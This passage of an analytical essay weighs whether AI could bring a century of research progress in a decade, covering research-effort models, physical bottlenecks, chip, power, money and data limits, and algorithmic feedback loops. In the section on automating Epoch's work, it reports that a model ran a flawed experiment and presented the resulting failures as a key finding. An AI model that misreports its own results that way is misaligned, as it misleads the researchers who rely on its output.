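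This assumes that research effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If it grows steadily instead, the early years contribute little and the total rise has to be larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the necessary growth at around 100% a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. That is right if AI has already doubled total research effort when the decade begins. Starting from today's level, effort would have to grow 2.2x a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade. Both figures are far below the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario.

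The strength of crowding matters more. With λ at 0.5, the 620-fold figure becomes about 2,900, and with λ at 1 it becomes about 290. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, which found that about half of the apparent crowding arises because the most able people become researchers first. Each new copy of an AI model is as able as the last, so λ could be higher for AI. But copies also share blind spots, which could make them duplicate each other's work more than people do.

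A more serious doubt is that the returns to extra researchers may not follow a power law. AI workers would probably first take on the work that is easiest to divide up. Adding more of them would then help less and less, because the remaining work would consist of experiments that have to be done one after another. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then multiplies the growth rate by 13, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

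It is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches 13 times its present rate only at the end of the decade. Growth would average about 7 times today's rate over the decade, which gives about 70 years of progress even if ideas got no harder to find. Both versions assume that a small increase in research effort has the same effect today, so current data can hardly distinguish them.

### When research needs more than thinking

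The L in Jones's equation treats research as pure thinking, but a drug trial can take years and a physicist may need a particle accelerator. Multiplying AI workers does not multiply trials or accelerators. A common way to describe this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (0.7 · C^ρ + 0.3 · P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is cognitive work, P is physical inputs such as equipment and manual labour, and R is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight of 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending in the United States. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough cognitive work can make up for scarce physical inputs, but if σ is below 1, it can do so only up to a point. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = C^0.7 · P^0.3.

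Suppose C and P both start at 1 and only cognitive work grows. Effective research effort then rises by these factors:

| Elasticity σ | 10x cognitive work | 1,000x | 10 million x | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7x | 3.3x | 3.3x | 3.3x |
| 0.8 | 4.3x | 31x | 105x | 123x |
| 1 | 5.0x | 126x | 79,000x | No limit |
| 2 | 6.3x | 500x | 4.9 million x | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and physical inputs is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work brings most of the possible gain. Further increases add very little unless physical inputs grow too.

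The 10,000-fold rise that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to allow for physical constraints is about right if σ is exactly 1, the value in their footnote. Raising R 620-fold then takes 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800, times as much cognitive work. But if σ is below about 0.84 and physical inputs don't grow, no amount of cognitive work can raise R that much. A fairly small change in σ can therefore make their allowance more than enough or far too small.

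### How strong the bottlenecks are

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that σ is about 0.5 in a typical field. (He and Charles Jones are different economists.) His main evidence is a study he co-wrote, which estimated how a research team's output depends on its members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study measured how well people substitute for other people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI and equipment. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by nearly that much.

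His model divides research into many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. In it, a third of spending goes on machines and other non-labour costs. The table shows how much research could speed up at first if machines became infinitely good at their tasks.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.4x |
| All of the tasks machines do now | 2.25x |
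| Those, plus a quarter of human researchers' tasks | 4x |
| Those, plus half of human researchers' tasks | 9x |
| Those, plus 90% of human researchers' tasks | 225x |

The share of tasks AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. If AI takes over 80% of human researchers' tasks, machines need to become only about ten times as productive to speed up research tenfold. If it takes over less than about half, even infinitely productive machines wouldn't produce that speedup.

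The 225x figure also depends on telescopes, laboratories and chemicals becoming infinitely productive, which more AI workers wouldn't achieve. If AI did everything human researchers do, for free, and the costs of these other inputs stayed the same, research could speed up at most 9x by Jones's formula.

Even that is more optimistic than the 3.3x in the CES example, because Jones lets a laboratory buy more equipment with the money it saves on wages. One laboratory can do that at today's prices, but if every laboratory tried it at once, equipment would become scarce and expensive.

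Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slowest tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. If a third of the economy became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only 18%. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost, however much the existing machines improved.

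They then simulate a future in which automation gradually spreads through production and research. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of when businesses automated each task.

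In the faster simulation, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability is falling many times faster than that. But with weak links, cheaper AI adds little on tasks it already does, so growth depends mainly on how soon AI can do the rest. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation much earlier than Charles Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links.

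### Ways around the bottlenecks

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that technological progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold back the rest. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to make up a century's worth of progress, even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all.

Benjamin Jones argues that the economy has a second bottleneck. People still need the products of slow-moving fields, and they spend a smaller share of their money on a fast-moving field's products when those become very cheap. For example, software is about 2% of the American economy. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making software infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that a sector's share of spending can shrink in this way.

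Rapid progress in a few fields could still matter a great deal without raising productivity much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for overall growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

Another reply is that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI researchers could also re-examine data that people have already collected. These gains could be large but have limits. If nine out of ten drug candidates failed in trials, researchers who could predict every result would get ten times as many drugs from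 the same number of trials, but each trial would take just as long.

Simulation could replace some experiments entirely, especially in materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which in some ways would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. Benjamin Jones replies that it hasn't sped up drug design overall by much, because finding a protein's shape is only one step. Oettl (2026) similarly argues in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI is currently best at generating candidate designs, but drug developers also have to choose a disease target and a way to act on it.

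Physical inputs could grow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into running experiments under AI direction, and robots to take over later. In the CES example, the maximum gain in research effort rises in proportion to physical inputs. With σ at 0.5, a century of progress in a decade would need physical inputs to grow about 190-fold, or 1.7x a year. Moving people between jobs couldn't achieve that, so robots and automated laboratories would have to grow very rapidly. AI research is also limited by the compute it needs for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute for experiments.

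MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their replies make a good case that research would speed up substantially, but a weaker case that the whole economy would speed up tenfold. A tenfold speed-up would require either a higher σ than the available estimates or a large expansion of physical capacity.

### Whether AI does whole research jobs

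Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI can do. That work is mostly analysis and writing, which don't require a laboratory. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that AI could replace 65% of an employee's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it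 was testing, so a researcher who relied on the result would have been worse off than without it.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In Benjamin Jones's model, this change would be a rise in the share of automated tasks. It could happen quite suddenly, because even when a model meets 90% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix its mistakes until it reliably meets all of them.

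AI is improving quickly at completing whole jobs, though from a low base. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model completed 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 now completes 15.8%. Few of these projects resemble research, but as in research, every part has to be good enough.

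Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. After an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, models used at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and those used at OpenAI did so on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

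Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three- or fourfold. The growth of the gap is harder to interpret, because employees may give better models harder tasks, which could keep the success rate low even as the models improve.

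AI can also speed up research without doing whole jobs. Naam reports that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic made METR redact the strongest evidence, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

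Mathematics is the clearest case of AI making original discoveries. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof. In 2026 AI solved problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model helped with some of these and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model also set a record on Epoch's index of maths benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

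These results fit Benjamin Jones's prediction that AI could speed up research enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking. But Epoch's work is also almost entirely thinking, and a version of the same model failed at it. This is most likely because mathematicians can state a problem exactly and check the answer, while a research analyst has to decide which question is worth asking and notice when a result is wrong. Many sciences need that kind of judgement as well as laboratories, so the pace of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will speed them up.

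## Limits on chips, power, money and data

The supply of chips, power and money for AI is growing quickly, but more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Training compute can grow faster than the supply for a while because the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips and can take a larger share each year. At recent rates, their share can keep rising for roughly two to five years. Growth in training compute would then slow considerably, but would still be much faster than growth in the human research workforce.

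### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so reaching that level would take growth of 4x a year. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

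| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | Similar chip networks to 2024 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

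Epoch AI expected power to bind first, followed by chips.

Training runs were ahead of this path at first. Growth of 4x a year would have taken the largest run to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, but Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26. The same path leads to about 1.5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Nesov guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 used a fifth of that, so the largest runs may have fallen behind.

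A shortage of hardware can't explain this. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it could finish a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. Unless someone has kept such a run secret, developers have preferred to use their chips for other things.

### Chips and memory

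The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data don't yet include sales of Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin.

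Growth of 2.5x a year is slightly above the middle of the range in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips made would grow 1.3x to 2x a year and that chips would get 1.44x faster each year, for combined growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year. It calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

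An AI chip requires three main inputs, and only a few companies can supply each of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that hold the circuits for computation. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to those circuits. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging.

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity faster than expected. Its 2024 plans implied about 54,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI uses estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 for that date, almost five times the capacity two years earlier.

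Memory then became the bottleneck. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Micron has suggested that it can meet only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Memory rose from about half of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because newer chips carry much more of it.

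Extra memory and packaging are harder to get than extra logic wafers because AI already uses nearly all of the memory and packaging supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. These designers can outbid phone makers for wafers, so existing factories could in principle make enough logic wafers for about eight times as many AI chips. To supply more memory and packaging, manufacturers have to build new capacity or convert old lines.

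The shortage has raised prices but hasn't stopped growth. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Yet Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### Power and data centres

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold.

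Power has grown faster than the study expected. It projected that all AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030 and that the largest company might have a third of that. But OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have more than 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it does, it will reach the study's figure for the largest company about three years early.

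Single sites are growing quickly too, and the largest are approaching one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power use of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than power use, because newer chips do more work per watt.

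The sites now under construction suggest that growth in the computing power of the largest data centres will slow. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any site that sets a record in early 2028 should already be under construction. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be about 2.2x a year, compared with 3.3x on the recent trend. However, Epoch's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so it may not include a larger site.

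In nine months, a site the size of Hyperion could complete a run of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, a third of what the 2024 study estimated would be feasible by 2030. Developers could go further by linking several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra that way, and Epoch AI thinks fast enough connections would be cheap compared with the chips.

New power is affordable but can take a long time to arrive. Epoch estimated that even if developers had to pay for new gas power stations, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but connecting new plants to the grid in the United States has recently taken an average of five years, and new transmission lines take about ten.

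Local opposition could add to these delays. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can still build elsewhere, but few places have a gigawatt of power to spare. Data centres take a long time to build, so votes against new sites would mostly affect capacity in 2028 and later.

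### Money

The growth in chip sales, measured in computing power, depends mainly on rising spending. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more computing power each year. Together these give growth of 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5x a year. This closely matches the growth in chip sales, though partly by luck, since the capital spending also covers land, buildings and other equipment. If spending stopped growing, chip sales would grow by only about 1.5x a year.

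Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by five large technology companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. By late October 2026, these companies had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg, including some leases lasting up to 30 years.

These companies can no longer pay for such growth out of current income. Their operating cash flow is growing only 23% a year, and Epoch AI projected in June that their combined spending would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Trends up to early 2026 suggested that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but it had turned negative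 at both by October 2026.

All five companies are still profitable and can raise money from investors. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares. Younger companies can also borrow large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the project. Lenders provided much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

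Larger companies backed most of the loans. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of debt for chips if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of that debt and 8.5% on a riskier portion without Broadcom's backing. Google provides similar backing for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term, which seems right. But the guarantors themselves depend on the AI boom, so a loss of confidence could make borrowing harder for everyone at once.

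Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If that's right, growth in chip sales will soon fall to about 1.5x a year. But Wall Street's recent forecasts have been far too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

### Data

Text could run out before chips or power do. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates, while the largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. The amount of usable text could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens.

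Needs for data grow more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a dataset of D tokens suits a model with D/20 parameters. Putting this into the rule of thumb for training compute gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 · D²

With this rule, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 would need about 820 trillion.

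Text runs out much sooner if developers train smaller models on more of it. Patel and Han report that leading models train on up to 100 times the recommended amount. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support a run of only 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 4 used. The largest models probably don't go that far, but even ten times the recommended amount would lower the limit to 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

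Developers can also train on the same text several times. The study's highest estimate assumes that they discard 80% of the data as low quality and train on the rest ten times, which doubles the effective amount. This is generous, because a model probably learns less from each additional pass.

Images and video could add about as much training data as all the text on the web. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second as 22 tokens, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. But the plausible range for one image is 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knows how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning.

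The most promising way around the limit is synthetic data, which is text written by an AI model. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing model, and no new human text is available. By the study's estimate, step-by-step reasoning makes the existing model's text as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute, but writing it takes ten times as much compute as usual. If the existing model has N parameters, writing each token this way takes about 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP. The new model has √10 (about 3.16) times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.16N, or about 19N FLOP per token.

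Making the data would therefore cost about as much as training on it. Doubling the cost of a run is a serious expense, but with training compute growing 5x a year, it would set a developer back by only about five months. The bigger uncertainty is whether training on synthetic data works. A model trained on too much of it may stop improving or get worse, and the study found no example of the method working at full scale in pretraining. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results.

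Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because models learn from their own attempts at tasks. If most of the growth in training compute goes to reinforcement learning, developers will need more tasks rather than more text. Data is therefore the least certain of the limits, and probably matters most for pretraining.

### How long a training run can last

Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but beyond about nine months this stops being worthwhile. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is e^(−gL) times as good as the technology available at the deadline, so its effective compute is proportional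 to

L · e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3x a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. So g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the longest worthwhile run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improved 10x a year, the limit would be 4.6 months.

The calculation assumes that a developer can't change its chips or methods during a run. In practice, it can add new chips partway through and apply better post-training methods at the end. This makes long runs somewhat more attractive.

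Training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year. If that trend continues, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit on their length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless developers added chips faster than before.

Communication delays also limit how much training fits into a fixed period, however many chips a developer has. Training processes batches of text one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals take time to travel between chips. The 2024 study puts this limit at least 15 times above 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so it shouldn't matter before 2030.

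### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Training compute can't keep growing 5x a year indefinitely if the supply of chips grows only 2.5x a year. If the leading developers' total compute also grew 5x a year, their share of the world's chips would double every year, and that share can't exceed 100%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation then, assuming chips take about three months to install.

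| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
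| **All five** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** |

The total number of chips in operation is also uncertain. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five developers used about half of them. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or serves models from smaller developers.

The three largest users had about 28% of the chips in operation. If a group of developers has a share s, its compute grows by a factor d a year, and the world's grows by a factor w, the group reaches 100% after

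t = ln(1/s)/ln(d/w)

years. With a share of 25% and growth of 5x against 2.5x, that takes exactly two years, since the share doubles to 50% and then to 100%.

| Growth of developers and of the world | Starting share 15% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x and 2.5x a year | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 4x and 2.5x a year | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 4x and 3x a year | 6.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |

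The last row is closest to what happened in 2025, when OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled and the world's stock tripled. But the stock's growth has since slowed to about 2.6x a year, so the middle row may be a better guide to the near future. The leading developers will never get every chip, because other companies need them and long contracts tie up many of those in the cloud. If the limit is 70% of the stock, a group that starts with 25% and doubles its share each year would reach it in 18 months.

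The largest training run could grow faster than its developer's total compute by taking a larger share of it. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1% of that. If the largest run's share of its developer's compute rose from 1% to 25%, training compute could grow 5x a year for another four or five years, even if the developer's total compute grew only 2.5x a year.

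Developers have shown little sign of wanting to devote a much larger share of their compute to a final training run. The 2024 study assumed that a company would put about 80% of its chips into training when it began a large run. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI, and experiments usually take up most of a developer's research compute. A much larger final run would leave less compute for customers and experiments. The limit on developers' total compute matters more than the limit on a single run, because it also restricts the number of experiments and AI workers they can run.

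### Growth after the share stops rising

Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing 5x a year, with each dollar buying 1.49x as much computing power each year, the world's spending on AI would have to rise 3.4x a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $38 trillion in 2030, nearly a third of the world's current annual output. Growth of 4x a year would still require about $19 trillion in 2030.

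Epoch AI thinks such spending would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Investing that much would then make sense, because the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year and AI that could replace them would be worth a large part of that. But AI would have to be doing much of the economy's work by the end of the decade, and weak links could easily delay that.

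Slower growth in compute is therefore much more likely. The table shows how fast the number of AI workers would then grow if better methods still reduced the compute needed for training threefold a year. As before, the result depends on whether the cost of running a model falls in proportion to growth in effective training compute or only in proportion to the square root of that growth.

| Spending on chips | Growth in compute | AI workers, cost falls in proportion | AI workers, cost falls with the square root |
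|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7x a year | 2.5x a year | 19x a year | 6.8x a year |
| Stays constant | 1.5x a year | 6.7x a year | 3.2x a year |
| Only replaces old chips | None | 3x a year | 1.7x a year |

All of these rates far exceed the 4.4% annual growth in the number of human researchers. Even at 1.7x a year, the number of AI workers would double every 15 months, compared with about 16 years for human researchers. If spending stayed constant, growth would also remain above the 2x to 2.7x a year needed, starting from parity, for the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

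The bottom row is less certain, because part of the 3x a year from methods seems to come from making training runs larger. If research alone contributes 1.8x, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the number of AI workers would grow only 1.3x to 1.8x a year on a fixed stock of chips. That would still be much faster than human population growth, but too slow to produce a century of progress in a decade.

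## Whether efficiency gains will slow down or speed up

AI now does part of the research that produces better methods. If each gain in efficiency lets AI find the next one sooner, methods could improve faster and faster without any new chips. Progress will slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The best available estimate suggests that this software feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. But AI's contribution is growing, and outsiders can't measure it well.

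### When AI research speeds itself up

The outcome depends heavily on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If A is algorithmic efficiency and I is cumulative research input, then

A ∝ I^r

If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes methods four times as efficient, but if r is 0.5, it makes them only 1.4 times as efficient. In Jones's model of research, r equals λ/(1−φ), and the values MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the whole economy give an r of about 0.3.

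Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months, and one unit of research is a month's work at the starting speed.

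| Doubling of efficiency | Research speed | Research needed if r = 2 | Time | Research needed if r = 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 17 | 8.5 months | 48 | 24 months |
| Third | 4 | 24 | 6 months | 192 | 48 months |

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some factor it omits would have to stop the process.

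The results are less dramatic when r is close to 1. With the same first doubling time, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would take about 8 years if r were 1.1 and about 14 years if r were 0.9. Both would be fast by historical standards.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency has been growing steadily, r is its logarithmic growth rate divided by that of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have grown threefold a year, which makes r equal to ln 3/ln 3, or 1, exactly the threshold.

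Small changes in the inputs move r above or below the threshold between efficiency gains slowing down and speeding up. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and estimates of efficiency growth vary even more.

| Growth in efficiency | r if research effort grows 2x a year | r if it grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year, from experiments with small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.8x a year, leaving out gains from larger training runs | 0.8 | 0.5 |
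| 3x a year, the usual figure for pretraining | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10x a year, including post-training | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These figures can't show whether r is above 1. Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people, experiments and AI assistance, and developers don't publish how much they spend on each. Research effort may also have started growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains didn't speed up to match, r is lower than the older data imply.

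According to Epoch AI, some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosive feedback loop look too unlikely. They also left out methods that work better in larger training runs, which made it look too likely. Epoch AI doesn't know which error matters more.

### How much better AI helps research

The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Improving a model doesn't add human researchers or experiments, so the real increase in research effort may be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this increase using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

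In their data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points. Each point has to raise research effort by about 15% for it to double as well.

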